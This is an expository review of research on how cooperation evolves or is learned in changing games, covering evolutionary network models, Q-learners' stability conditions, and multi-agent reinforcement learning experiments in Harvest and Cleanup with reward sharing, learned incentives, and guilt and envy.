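Players with no memory or foresight can evolve to cooperate if the damage from defection stays within the pair that caused it. *Evolutionary dynamics with game transitions* models players on a network, each of whom always cooperates or always defects. Every pair of neighbours plays its own donation game. Mutual cooperation leads the pair to game 1, and any other outcome leads it to game 2. Once a pair has settled into its game, each player earns the following amounts.

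| | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | b₁ − c | −c |
| Defects | b₂ | 0 |

If b₁ exceeds b₂ by more than c, the repeated game becomes a stag hunt instead of a prisoner's dilemma. Defection is still the better choice in any single round, but a defector receives only the smaller benefit, b₂, because defecting keeps the pair in the less valuable game.

In the paper, selection favours cooperation if one cooperator is more likely to take over a population of defectors than one defector is to take over a population of cooperators. When players compare payoffs with a random neighbour, this requires b₁ − b₂ > 2c, however many neighbours each player has. If the two games are the same, selection never favours cooperation under this rule.

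The result differs if players die at random and their neighbours compete to fill the empty place. With k neighbours each, selection then favours cooperation in a large population when

b₁/c > k − [(k − 1)/2] × (b₁ − b₂)/c.

For a single game, this reduces to b/c > k, which is very hard to meet in a dense network. With 100 neighbours and c = 1, the benefit must exceed 100. If the benefits in the two games differ by just 1, the threshold for b₁ falls to 50.5. If mutual cooperation instead leads to the poorer game and one-sided defection to the richer one, the threshold rises to 150.5.

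The game played after mutual defection has no effect here, since two permanent defectors earn nothing in either game. For WSLS players, the game played after a one-sided defection had no effect. The feedback that best supports cooperation therefore depends on both the payoffs and how players respond to each other.

Whether cooperation evolves also depends on the type of dilemma. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to networks in which some players have many more neighbours than others. It measured the threshold benefit, relative to c, at which a single cooperator takes over more often than expected by chance. On a network with a few very well-connected players, letting the game change lowered this threshold from 9.92 to 6.84 in the donation game.

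In the snowdrift game, letting the game change raised the threshold instead. Two drivers want to clear a blocked road. If either clears it, both receive the benefit b, and if both help, they share the cost c. The comparison below covers both dilemmas on a large network of linked pairs around one central player, where the richer and poorer benefits differ by 1.

| Threshold for b₁, with c = 1 | Fixed game | Changing game |
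|---|---|---|
| Donation game | 8.0 | 5.6 |
| Snowdrift game | 1.13 | 1.52 |

This is because a lone cooperator in the snowdrift game benefits from her own work. If her partner's defection moves them to the poorer game, she earns b₂ − c instead of b₁ − c. In the donation game, a lone cooperator gets −c in either game, so the move hurts only the defector. Zhang and colleagues found the same contrast in real social networks, including a karate club and a group of grooming monkeys.

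The harm to cooperation depends partly on how one measures success. On networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours, changing the snowdrift game made no difference to whether cooperators were more likely than defectors to take over. Changing the cost instead of the benefit can also make cooperation harder to establish. This happened even in the donation game when the cost to cooperators fell after mutual cooperation but rose after any other outcome.

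Changing games also raised the threshold in a two-player public goods game, which seems to contradict Hilbe and colleagues' results for four players. But Zhang and colleagues' players cannot respond to a defection, so a lone cooperator keeps contributing to a less productive pool, whereas a WSLS player stops. Zhang and colleagues derived their thresholds for weak selection, where payoffs only slightly affect who reproduces, but their simulations showed the same pattern under strong selection.

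*Evolutionary Dynamics Based on Reputation in Networked Populations with Game Transitions* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper involving three of the same researchers, adds reputation to changing donation games. In its model, 1,600 players on a network copy neighbours based on payoff and reputation, with a weight of one-fifth on reputation. With c = 1, populations almost always reached full cooperation once b₁ exceeded b₂ by more than 1.6. When the difference was 1.4 (b₁ = 2.5, b₂ = 1.1), 938 of 1,000 runs on a square grid ended in full cooperation and 62 in full defection.

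Giving more weight to reputation increased cooperation, but the difference between the games had a larger effect. This is weak evidence about reputation in the ordinary sense, because a player's reputation in the model depends on how many neighbours cooperate, not on the player's own behaviour, so a defector surrounded by cooperators gains a good reputation. In a variant where reputation also multiplied the payoffs that players compared, a few such defectors survived for a long time.

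### What players know about each other and about the state

Players might do better if they learned what kind of partner they had. In *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games*, Patra, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) model a player who starts with no opinion about her partner. After each round, she updates her estimate of how likely the partner is to cooperate, given the state and her own last move. She then treats the partner as she believes the partner treats her.

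Patra and colleagues tested this Bayesian strategy against 16 simple rivals that respond only to the state and the partner's last move. Cooperation had a benefit of 10 in the richer game and 2 in the poorer one, at a cost of 1 in both, and interactions lasted ten rounds on average. Any defection in the richer game moved the players to the poorer one. The Bayesian strategy beat ten rivals when both players had to cooperate to return to the richer game, nine when the return was automatic, and eight when one cooperator was enough. It was vulnerable to unconditional cooperators because two Bayesian players sometimes defect against each other while they are still learning.

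Adding the Bayesian strategy to an evolving population increased cooperation, but the comparison strongly favoured it. Patra and colleagues left out every rival that answers cooperation with cooperation in the richer game, including Tit-for-Tat. WSLS was also absent because it depends on a player's own last move. The simulations show that Bayesian players can bring cooperation to a population without other reciprocators, but not that they do better than simpler reciprocators would.

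Knowledge of the state has mixed effects. *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues, 2023) compares populations that can see which game they are playing with populations that can't. Both can remember the previous round's moves. In two of the paper's examples, the benefits are 1.8 and 1.3, the cost is 1, and any defection in game 1 leads to game 2.

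In the first example, players return from game 2 to game 1 after one round whatever they do. Players who can't see the state can sustain cooperation only with ordinary WSLS. After a defection, both players defect in game 2 and then resume cooperation in game 1, where they get the full benefit. The defector gains 1 and loses only 0.8, so cooperation fails.

Players who can see the state can do better by continuing to defect when they return to game 1 and resuming cooperation only when they are next in game 2. The original defector then misses two rounds of cooperation, worth 0.8 each, and loses another 0.5 by spending a cooperative round in the poorer game. The players also have reason to cooperate in game 2, because a player who defected there would gain 1 but lose 1.3 through another round of mutual defection and another cooperative round in game 2. In the simulations, informed populations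 consistently learned to cooperate, while uninformed ones mostly defected.

In the second example, players leave game 2 only if at least one of them cooperates there. WSLS players now resume cooperation in game 2 without needing to know which game they are in, so a defector loses 1.3 and WSLS is stable. Both populations mostly cooperated, but the one that could not see the state cooperated more. Players who could see the state had 256 possible strategies instead of 16. Some of these strategies differed from WSLS only in situations that rarely arose, so they could spread by chance, and a few of them then let defectors invade.

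Across the many games that Kleshnina and colleagues compared, information usually increased cooperation, and cases like the second example were exceptions. Their model gives both players the same information. It doesn't cover games in which only one player knows the state, according to *does staying informed help us cooperate*, an announcement from the Institute of Science and Technology Austria. Unequal information is likely in a fishery, where one captain may have much better data on the stock than another.

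## When do simple self-interested learners come to cooperate?

In the evolutionary models described so far, players copied strategies from others who earned more. To do this, players must see how others play and what they earn, and must want the same things as them. Barfuss, Flack and colleagues (2025), in *Collective cooperative intelligence*, point out that these assumptions are hard to apply when players' situations differ. A captain who never sees her neighbours' accounts can learn only from her own catches.

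An imitator also copies a whole strategy, such as WSLS, at once, while a learner has to work out each response separately by trying it as the other player changes too. Learners may therefore never reach an equilibrium even if one exists. For instance, two learners who nearly always defect get little evidence of what follows mutual cooperation.

### How a Q-learner learns

Q-learning is a simple and widely used form of reinforcement learning. A Q-learner keeps a table of estimates, Q(o, a), of the total discounted payoff it can expect if it takes action a after observing o. The observation might be both players' last moves or the state of a fish stock. After each move, the learner updates the entry it has just tried:

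new Q(o, a) = Q(o, a) + η × [r + γ × (highest Q after the next observation) − Q(o, a)].

Here r is the payoff it has just received, and η is the learning rate. Suppose η = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, and that after a round of mutual cooperation a captain values cooperating at 20 and defecting at 22. She defects and earns 5, but the other captain is now likely to retaliate, and her best estimate for this new situation is only 10. Defecting now appears to be worth 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14, so she lowers her estimate from 22 to 22 + 0.1 × (14 − 22) = 21.2. After two more such experiences her estimate is 19.8, and she prefers to cooperate.

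The learner usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with probability ε it explores by choosing at random. With two actions, it therefore has probability ε/2 of taking the action with the lower estimate. Some learners also average a batch of B experiences before updating the table.

### Which behaviour is stable

Geng and colleagues derived conditions under which learners who care only about their own payoffs keep cooperating. They assume that every agent follows a certain behaviour, then calculate the discounted return from each action at each observation if the agent goes back to that behaviour afterwards. The behaviour is stable if the prescribed action has strictly the highest return for every agent and observation. Small errors in the agents' estimated returns then don't change which actions they prefer. Each agent therefore faces partners whose behaviour is fixed, so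 its estimates converge as a single learner's would.

The same criterion applies to actor–critic learners, which store their probabilities of choosing each action separately from their value estimates. The table shows the conditions that apply when exploration is rare and the lowest γ that meets them with the payoffs in Geng and colleagues' simulations. The cost c is always 1.

| Game | Stable behaviour | Condition | Lowest γ |
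|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated donation game, b = 5 | GRIM | γ > c/b | 0.20 |
| Repeated donation game, b = 5 | WSLS | γ > c/(b − c) | 0.25 |
| Reputation game, b = 5, labels seen 90% of the time (q = 0.9) | help only partners who look good | γq > c/b | 0.22 |
| Two-state donation game, b_A = 5, b_B = 2 | cooperate in state A only | γ > c/b_A | 0.20 |
| Two-state donation game, b_A = 5, b_B = 2 | cooperate in both states | γ > c/(b_A − b_B) | 0.33 |
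| Two-state public goods game, four players, M_A = 2.8, M_B = 1.2 | cooperate in both states | n < M_A + γ(M_A − M_B) | 0.75 |

The first two thresholds are the same as for patient, selfish players who calculate their best replies, so learners do not need to be more patient to maintain cooperation. But two learners cannot both settle on Tit-for-Tat, because the best reply to it in this game is either to always cooperate or to always defect.

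In the reputation game, agents meet changing partners and carry a label that is good if they cooperated and bad if they defected. A defector saves c, but with probability q her next partner sees her label and refuses to help, so she loses b. Cooperating is therefore better when qb > c. This condition applies only because Geng and colleagues required agents to defect against partners who looked bad and let them learn only how to treat the others. Helping a bad partner improves an agent's label as much as helping a good one, so agents free to choose would help both, and defectors would lose nothing.

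Geng and colleagues also examined the "leading eight" norms, under which a good player can refuse to help a bad one without losing her good label. If players always see each other's labels, cooperation under these norms is stable when γ > c/b.

Learners must still come to use the labels in compatible ways. In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), agents received an extra reward based on a simulated encounter with themselves. This raised cooperation but did not solve the coordination problem. When b was five times c, the extra reward guaranteed at least 90% cooperation if the researchers also made 5% of the population agents meant to promote cooperation.

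### Why larger groups fail

With multipliers of 2.8 and 1.2, no group of five or more can meet the condition for the public goods game. A defector gains 1 − 2.8/n by keeping her token, but she also has a 1/n chance of causing a round in the degraded state, which would lower her payoff by 1.6. For very patient players, the expected loss is therefore 1.6/n, which is smaller than the gain when n is five or more.

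| Players | Gain from defecting once | Expected later loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.16 |

Slower recovery can help larger groups cooperate by making the damage last longer. If a fully cooperating group restores the productive state with a probability of only 0.1 per round, the largest group that can sustain cooperation at γ = 0.999 rises from 4 to 18, according to Geng and colleagues' general formula.

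### Exploration and forgiveness

The table assumes that exploration is very rare. When learners explore more, GRIM becomes fragile, and surprisingly, patience undermines it. Suppose two GRIM players have lapsed into mutual defection. A player who cooperates in one round loses c, but with probability ε/2 the other player explores in the same round and mutual cooperation resumes. It then lasts for about 2/ε rounds, until the other player next defects by accident. For a very patient player, the expected gain from trying is about b − c. This exceeds c if b is more than twice c, so she would rather try to restore cooperation than defect forever.

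With b = 5, c = 1 and ε = 0.01, GRIM is stable only for γ between 0.20 and 0.985. When ε is 0.1, the upper limit falls to 0.89. WSLS has no upper limit because its players return to cooperation after a round of mutual defection. It is stable for γ above 0.26 when ε is 0.01 and above 0.32 when ε is 0.1.

The two-state donation game follows the same pattern. Learners who cooperate only in the productive state behave like GRIM players, and with Geng and colleagues' payoffs this behaviour is also unstable above a γ of 0.985 when ε is 0.01. Cooperating in both states remains stable. Unconditional cooperation is never stable in a fixed repeated game, but here defecting saves 1 and lowers the next round's benefit from 5 to 2, even if the partner doesn't react.

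### Escaping from mutual defection

Always Defect is also stable in all of these games when exploration is rare, so the conditions don't explain how learners begin to cooperate. Geng and colleagues studied this with simulated Q-learners whose tables favoured defection after every observation. The learners had a γ of 0.999, a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 64 experiences, and their exploration rate fell from 1 to 0.01.

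Over 100 runs, agents typically moved from Always Defect to WSLS in the repeated game, and to cooperation in both states of the two-state donation game. In the public goods game, cooperation emerged in groups of three but became less common as the groups grew. Starting from defection matters less than it might seem, because agents with an exploration rate of 1 choose at random, whatever their tables favour. The runs used a γ of 0.999, far above every threshold in the first table, so they provide little evidence about less patient learners.

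Geng and colleagues attribute the escape to chance. A small batch can give a misleading estimate of an action's payoff, and fluctuations in these estimates shrink in proportion to 1/√B, where B is the batch size. Cutting the batch from 64 experiences to 16 therefore doubles the fluctuations. In a separate simulation of a one-round stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 0, 2 and 1 for R, S, T and P, learners with smaller batches switched from defection to cooperation sooner. If two learners happen to try cooperation together, each receives 4, and in a small batch this one success can outweigh the failures.

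Chance can also destroy cooperation, so the payoffs determine which change is more common. When exploration is rare, the rate of escape from defection in a stag hunt falls roughly as

exp[−(B/η) × (P − S)²/(R − S)²],

and the rate at which cooperation breaks down falls roughly as

exp[−(B/η) × (R − T)²/(T − P)²].

With the payoffs above, the fractions are 1/16 and 4, so learners leave defection far more readily than cooperation. If T were 3.5 and P were 2, the fractions would be 1/4 and 1/9, and learners would leave cooperation more readily than defection. In that case, small batches would speed up changes in both directions but leave learners defecting most of the time.

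In *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) had already studied Q-learners who remember one round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Valuing future rewards, exploring little and having a small learning rate helped those learners cooperate. In *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning* (2011), fluctuations also shrank with the square root of the batch size, but they produced continual cycles between cooperation and defection instead of settled cooperation.

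Geng and colleagues also simulated agents that learned which whole strategy to use, a process closer to copying. The agents could choose among 100 strategies, each with one probability of cooperating after the partner cooperated and another after the partner defected. They moved from Always Defect through Tit-for-Tat to a generous version of Tit-for-Tat that forgives about a quarter of defections. They then cycled among several strategies, while cooperation stayed close to 100%. The agents had an easier task than ordinary Q-learners because the researchers calculated each strategy's long-run payoff for them.

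### Cooperation from too little exploration

Learners sometimes cooperate even where defection always pays more. In a one-round donation game, Geng and colleagues found that two identical Q-learners that start with high enough estimates can go on cooperating if

ε < 1 − √(c/b).

With b = 2 and c = 1, this means an exploration rate below 0.29. At a rate of 0.01, cooperation is the preferred action about 99.5% of the time.

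While both learners prefer cooperation, they rarely try defection, so their estimate of its value rises slowly. When it overtakes the estimate for cooperation, both switch to defection at the same time. Defecting now earns almost no reward, and since they do it nearly every round, its estimate soon drops. The estimate for cooperation has hardly changed, so they go back to cooperating. Because they switch together, they rarely exploit a cooperator for long. With enough exploration, they update both estimates at similar rates and learn to defect.

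Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, show how long cooperation can seem stable before it collapses. Their Q-learners had no memory and played a prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs. They chose actions with higher estimated values more often, instead of exploring at a fixed rate. In one run with γ = 0.8, the learners started with cooperation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 and seemed to settle on mutual cooperation. After about two million steps, cooperation collapsed, and the learners eventually began to oscillate indefinitely.

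Earlier mathematical models of Q-learning missed this because they assumed that learners update every estimate at every step, and so predicted that behaviour would settle within a few hundred steps. With the main settings in Goll and colleagues' model, learners with a γ below about 0.75 eventually settle at a cooperation probability of 0.23, while more patient ones generally oscillate instead of settling. These learners cannot respond to past moves and the game never changes, so defecting now does not reduce later rewards, and patience gives them no reason to cooperate. Long-lasting cooperation in a simulation is therefore weak evidence that the learners have any reason to cooperate.

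### Learning under the threat of collapse

When defection may destroy a shared environment, it has later consequences that patient learners take into account. Barfuss, Donges and colleagues (2020), in *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy*, studied this situation with learners who cannot retaliate against each other. *Collective cooperative intelligence* gives a two-player example. In a prosperous environment, the players play a public goods game, and each defector adds 0.1 to the chance of collapse. After a collapse, each player loses 5 every round until the environment recovers, and the chance of recovery is only 0.01 per round.

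Barfuss and colleagues followed learning from 250 random starting points, using equations that average out chance. When γ was below 0.7, the learners always ended in full defection, and when it was above 0.85, they always ended in full cooperation. Between these values, the outcome depended on where they started. If γ rose slowly during learning, defectors switched to cooperation at about 0.83 and switched back only when γ had fallen to 0.7. Two equally patient pairs can therefore behave in opposite ways if their histories differ.

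Above 0.85, these learners leave mutual defection without any help from chance, unlike those in Geng and colleagues' games. Under the threat of collapse, one player's cooperation reduces a risk that would hurt even a pair of defectors, so a patient learner has a reason to cooperate first. In Geng and colleagues' two-state donation game, one defection is enough to bring about the degraded state, so a lone cooperator can't prevent it. In their public goods game, a lone cooperator makes degradation less likely but gains nothing from this, because players who all defect earn zero in both states.

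A severe enough threat can also sustain cooperation in larger groups. Barfuss, Donges and colleagues find that as the number of players grows, the severity of collapse at which the incentives change converges to a fixed value per player. This value doesn't depend on the multiplier on contributions, probably because a contributor's own return is close to zero in a large group.

### Longer memories and unequal players

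These results come from games in which learners distinguish only a few situations. Two players who remember one round can face four situations, but if they remember ten rounds, they can face more than a million. A learner that keeps a table has to try each action in each situation, so it may take far too long to find a cooperative strategy even if that strategy is stable. When there are too many situations for a table, researchers use neural networks, which apply what they learn in one situation to similar ones. Geng and colleagues' proofs don't cover learners that use neural networks.

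The players in these games are also alike. Geng and colleagues' criterion has to hold for every agent, so one unusual player can disrupt cooperation. In the two-state donation game with benefits of 5 and 2, a captain whose cost of cooperating is above 3 does better by defecting when the others cooperate unconditionally, however patient she is. Geng and colleagues leave unequal players, longer memories, punishment and opting out of the game to future work.

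## What do simulations with neural-network agents show?

Two simulated worlds, Harvest and Cleanup, have become standard tests for agents that use neural networks. In both, agents move around a grid and earn 1 point for each apple they pick. Harvest is a commons, like the fishery, and Cleanup is a public good.

### Harvest and Cleanup

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) describes versions of both worlds for five agents. In Harvest, an apple can grow back only if others remain within two squares of it. Its chance of regrowing is 0.05 per step with three or more apples nearby, 0.02 with two and 0.005 with one. Regrowth therefore takes 20 steps on average with three or more apples nearby and 200 with only one.

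An agent that picks the last apples in a patch immediately gets all the points for them, while the lost regrowth hurts everyone who would have harvested there. If it leaves them, another agent may take them first. Selfish learners therefore tend to strip the patches.

In Cleanup, apples grow in an orchard while waste builds up in a river some distance away. Apples grow more slowly as waste increases, and stop growing when it covers 40% of the river. Each episode (one play of the game) starts with waste just above that level, and a new piece appears every two steps on average. Agents have to leave the orchard to clean the river. Cleaning earns no reward, and the resulting apples go to whoever is in the orchard. Selfish learners prefer to wait there, but if they all do, no apples grow.

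Both worlds are also hard to learn. An agent that tries cleaning gets no reward until apples appear and it walks back to pick them, so it may never connect the reward to the cleaning. Selfish learners can fail because cooperating doesn't increase their own reward, or because the reward comes too late for them to link it to cooperating. Better training might solve the second problem even if the agents remain selfish.

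### How much sharing do seven agents need?

Willis and colleagues tried to rule out poor learning when they estimated s*, the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while still having an incentive to cooperate. They used versions of the two worlds called Commons Harvest and Clean Up, each for up to seven agents. They first trained one agent alone and then added others one at a time, so that agents learned how the world worked before they had to deal with each other. Each agent had its own network, and each stage lasted 9,000 episodes of 2,000 steps. They repeated the process with five random seeds, which gave the agents different starting points and experiences.

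During this first phase, agents kept everything they earned. In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four kept the apples growing in all five runs. With five or more agents, cooperation collapsed. Picking more apples raised each agent's reward at first, but once all of them did it, they quickly emptied every patch and nothing grew back.

The researchers then made agents in groups of seven share part of their rewards equally with the other six, and increased that part in stages. An agent that keeps 25% of its reward receives 12.5% of each of the other six agents' rewards, which corresponds to α = 0.5. The table shows the average total reward near the threshold in each world.

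| Share each agent keeps | Equivalent α | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 0.40 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 0.60 | 524 | 4,289 |

Willis and colleagues chose the largest share at which the total was not statistically worse than the best they measured. This puts s* between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up. At the lower end of each range, where the agents did cooperate, the weight on each of the other agents' rewards is about 0.4 in Commons Harvest and 0.5 in Clean Up.

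The difference between the two worlds is less certain than these ranges suggest. In Clean Up, the total at a share of 0.29 was worse than the best total (p = 0.06), which counted as significant because the researchers used a cut-off of 0.1. With the more common cut-off of 0.05, both worlds would have the same s*.

The estimates also depend on where training starts. Agents began sharing only after they had learned selfish habits, so the test measures what it takes to escape mutual defection. A rough new calculation suggests that preserving restraint in Commons Harvest may take much less concern for others. Suppose that picking an extra apple gains an agent 1 and costs the group L in later apples, shared equally. If selfish agents show restraint in groups of four but not five, L is between about 4 and 5. An α of (7 − L)/(6L), or roughly 0.07 to 0.13, would be enough in a group of seven.

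The true figure could be higher, since L may change with the size of the group. But a gap between the two estimates makes sense, because the apples that one agent spares soon disappear anyway when six others are stripping the patches. Willis and colleagues also found that agents could learn to cooperate while keeping slightly more than s* if they had just been trained on their own and had no selfish habits towards others to overcome.

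Agents count as cooperating here if they do as well as agents trained to maximise the group's total, even though that may fall short of the best possible result. In Commons Harvest, seven cooperating agents collected less than one agent had collected alone. With full sharing, all seven would have gained if one had harvested as the lone agent did and the other six had stood idle in a corner.

Sharing also changed who did the work. In a recorded run of Clean Up before sharing, three agents cleaned at the start, left when apples appeared, and returned only after the apples had stopped growing. After training with sharing, one of them cleaned full-time and picked no apples. If agents keep 25% of their rewards and the other six pick equal numbers of apples, the cleaner ends up with 12.5% of the total and each harvester with 14.6%. Without a contract, a cleaner with equivalent concern for others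 would do the same work and receive nothing.

### A dilemma that was not one

Willis and colleagues tested a third world, Externality Mushrooms, which appears from its rules to be a social dilemma. Five agents can eat red mushrooms, which give the eater 1 point, or green ones, which give 2 points split equally among all five. An agent that eats a green mushroom instead of a red one gets 0.4 points instead of 1, but the group gets twice as much. There are also blue mushrooms, which give 3 points to the others and nothing to the eater, and orange ones, which destroy red ones.

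Yet making the agents share their rewards slightly lowered the total. This is because eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats a green one gets another 0.4 whenever anybody eats one of the green mushrooms that grow from it. Two extra green mushrooms bring it 0.8, more than the 0.6 it gave up, ignoring discounting and the red mushrooms that might have grown instead. Willis and colleagues found that selfish agents were generally better off with the more cooperative policies. The group's total was highest when one agent followed the more selfish policy, so the world also didn't meet their requirement that cooperating always raise the total.

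Selfish agents trained in groups of five from the start missed this and ate almost nothing but red mushrooms. Those trained on the curriculum learned to eat green ones, probably because an agent gets 2 points for eating a green mushroom when alone and 1 point when with one companion. They had already learned the value of green mushrooms by the time the immediate reward fell to 0.4. A researcher who saw only the first group might have concluded that the agents needed altruism, but a better way to learn was enough.

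### Agents that learn to pay each other

A selfish agent in the orchard has a reason to pay another agent to clean. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) built agents that learn to make such payments. They illustrate the problem with a game called Escape Room. In the two-player version, one agent must pull a lever and lose 1 point before the other can leave through a door and earn 10. Any payment between 1 and 10 points would leave both better off than if neither moved.

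Ordinary learners rarely find this arrangement reliably, even if they can give rewards as one of their actions. A payment changes the recipient's behaviour only after many rounds of learning, often in later episodes, while the payer bears the cost now. Yang and colleagues therefore gave each agent a second network that decides how much to pay the others, given what it sees and what they have just done. The agents learn in three steps:

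1. They play an episode, and each recipient adjusts its behaviour to earn more, counting the payments it received.
2. They play again with their new behaviour.
3. Each payer works out how a slightly different payment would have changed the recipient's behaviour, and how that would have changed the payer's own reward. It then adjusts its payments to earn more from the world, after subtracting what it paid.

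An agent that gives incentives to another doesn't value the other's reward at all. In Escape Room, these agents came close to the best total reward of 9, while ordinary selfish learners had a negative total. In Cleanup with two agents, one became a cleaner, and the other picked almost all the apples and gave the cleaner incentives. Their total reward approached that of agents trained centrally to maximise the group's reward.

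Paying others doesn't always lead to mutual cooperation, though. When Yang and colleagues paired a paying agent with an ordinary learner in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the payer induced its partner to cooperate and then defected against it. Their combined reward was close to −3, compared with −2 for mutual cooperation. When both agents could pay, they reached mutual cooperation. The method also assumes that recipients can't refuse a payment and each agent knows or can estimate how the others learn.

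With two agents in Cleanup, there is only one harvester to reward the cleaner. In a larger group, a harvester can leave the rewarding to others, which makes it a second-order free rider. Dong and colleagues found that learned incentives failed to produce stable cooperation in larger groups. The groups kept switching between cooperation and defection as agents that gave rewards did worse than harvesters that didn't.

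Their solution was to extend the similarity rule from their one-round game to neural-network agents. Each agent can reward another agent, fine it or leave it alone. The software groups agents by how much they have harvested and cleaned in the last ten steps, and pushes each agent to treat others as similar agents do. A harvester therefore tends to pay cleaners if other harvesters pay them. In Cleanup, Dong and colleagues describe four phases of learning:

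| Training steps | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Up to 2.0 million | Agents explore, have yet to learn to eat apples, and occasionally reward a cleaner by chance. |
| 2.0 to 3.3 million | Some agents reward cleaners while others benefit without paying, and the group's total rises and falls. |
| 3.3 to 3.9 million | Agents near the apples reward cleaners together and fine agents that stand by the waste without cleaning. |
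| After 3.9 million | Three agents harvest and pay the two that clean, and cooperation remains stable. |

Stable cooperation took about 5 million steps of experience. Dong and colleagues contrast this with roughly 100 million steps for a method that rewards agents for influencing each other. Yang and colleagues' method needed 2 million steps in Cleanup with three agents, but was less effective with more agents.

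Dong and colleagues tested whether the similarity rule was responsible by removing it and leaving the incentives in place. Performance fell sharply, especially in larger groups. In Cleanup with five or ten agents, it was worse than with every other method they tried, including ordinary selfish learning. Letting agents pay and fine each other can therefore reduce performance if they have no way to settle who bears the cost.

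Two features of the design make cooperation easier than it would be among selfish agents in general. First, giving another agent a reward of 1 reduces the giver's own reward by only 0.1, so most of the reward is created rather than transferred. Two agents that give each other a reward of 1 both gain 0.9, whatever they do in the orchard. Second, agents ignore the rewards they receive when deciding whom to reward, although a purely selfish agent would count them. Dong and colleagues excluded these rewards because agents that counted them learned to reward each other all the time and neglected the apples.

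Their results are also hard to compare with those for other versions of Harvest. In their version, apples regrew next to a single remaining apple ten times as fast as in Hughes and colleagues' version.

### Guilt and envy

Hughes and colleagues changed the agents' own rewards instead. They adapted a model of inequity aversion by the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in which people dislike both earning less than others (envy) and earning more (guilt). With the weights that worked best, the full reward is

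own reward − 5 × average shortfall − 0.05 × average lead.

An agent's shortfall is the average amount by which the other agents are ahead of it, counting zero for any that aren't ahead. Its lead is the average amount by which they are behind it, counting zero for any that aren't behind. Since agents in a changing world pick apples at different times, Hughes and colleagues compare running totals in which rewards count for less as they get older.

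This fading makes even the small weight on guilt matter. Suppose one agent picks an apple while the others have none, and its running total shrinks by 5% per step. The agent loses 0.05 in the first step, slightly less in the next, and so on. Before discounting, the losses add up to 0.05/0.05 = 1, which cancels the value of the apple.

Guilt worked well in Cleanup. When all five agents had it, two of them consistently cleaned large amounts of waste. Cleaning reduces guilt because it produces apples for agents that have fewer. But guilt worked only when most of the group had it, because agents without it could exploit the others. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little.

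In Harvest, one envious agent among five was enough to preserve the apples. Agents in both Harvest and Cleanup could fine each other, and the envious agent fined those that picked too much. The group ate far more apples but lost much of the gain to fines. Envy didn't help in Cleanup, where fining a free rider doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

This result probably depends a great deal on how little the punisher loses by imposing a fine. Each fine took 1 from the punisher and 50 from the target, compared with a ratio of 1 to 3 in Fehr and Gächter's experiment. Dong and colleagues describe this punishment as costless to the punisher, which isn't quite right, but the loss is small enough for one agent to police the other four.

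Hughes and colleagues also delayed the guilt and envy penalties, so that agents received them some time after the behaviour that caused them, and the benefit disappeared. This suggests that the penalties helped partly by giving agents an early signal of harm that would otherwise appear much later. An agent that could foresee the harm might therefore need smaller penalties to behave the same way.

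### Caring about the total, or about a fair share

Roesch and colleagues extend the selfishness level to changing games by adding the group's total reward, multiplied by a factor *a*, to each agent's own reward. For two players, they look for critical states, from which the choice between cooperative and selfish policies forms a social dilemma. They calculate the selfishness level in each critical state and take the highest, so a single state that allows serious exploitation can determine the result for the whole game.

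That calculation was too complex for Cleanup and Harvest, so Roesch and colleagues set the value of a by hand. A value of 100 noticeably raised the group's total in both worlds, averaged over five runs. This value corresponds to an α of 100/101, or about 0.99, so the experiment shows that nearly complete concern for others helps but gives little evidence of how much concern is needed. Roesch and colleagues did not measure how the agents divided the total.

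*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* also considers how rewards are divided among agents. It uses logarithmic utilities, as in its one-round games. Each agent maximises the logarithm of its own expected total reward, plus α times the sum of the same logarithms for the other agents. This objective, called proportional fairness, gives more weight to agents that have little.

In Cleanup with seven agents and α = 1, groups with this objective ate about 120 apples per episode by the end of training, and all seven agents got similar numbers. Groups that maximised the simple sum of rewards ate only about 40. In those groups, two agents did all the harvesting while the other five cleaned or did nothing. Their Gini coefficient was close to 0.8, where 0 means every agent gets the same amount and about 0.86 is the maximum for seven agents.

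The agents trained to maximise the total must have failed to learn how to do so, because 120 apples is better than 40 by that objective too. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the objective is a bad one. When everyone receives everyone's reward, an agent struggles to learn which apples its own behaviour produced. Proportional fairness reduces this noise because it divides each agent's gains by what that agent already expects. Training was also short, at 300,000 steps, compared with 18 million for each stage of Willis and colleagues' curriculum. Their seven agents did learn to cooperate in Clean Up when each received an equal share of the total.

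With proportional fairness, groups did best at α = 0.7. Groups at α = 0.2 cleaned too little, but those at α = 1 did worst, probably because the agents still had some trouble linking rewards to their own actions. For learning agents, complete concern for others can therefore be worse than partial concern, even when nobody exploits it. Similarly, the agents in Willis and colleagues' simulations did best in both worlds when they kept the share s* instead of sharing everything equally.

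The paper acknowledges that apples were plentiful for seven agents, which makes an even division easier. It proposes testing larger groups with slower regrowth. It does not prove that this kind of learning settles at an equilibrium.

### Has altruism emerged if a designer wrote it in?

Hughes and colleagues argue that training agents to maximise the group's total reward "assumes away the problem of emergent altruism", an objection that applies to much of this research. Because the designer has decided that the agents will care about each other, their cooperation can't explain where that concern comes from. It also doesn't show that selfish agents couldn't have cooperated in some other way.

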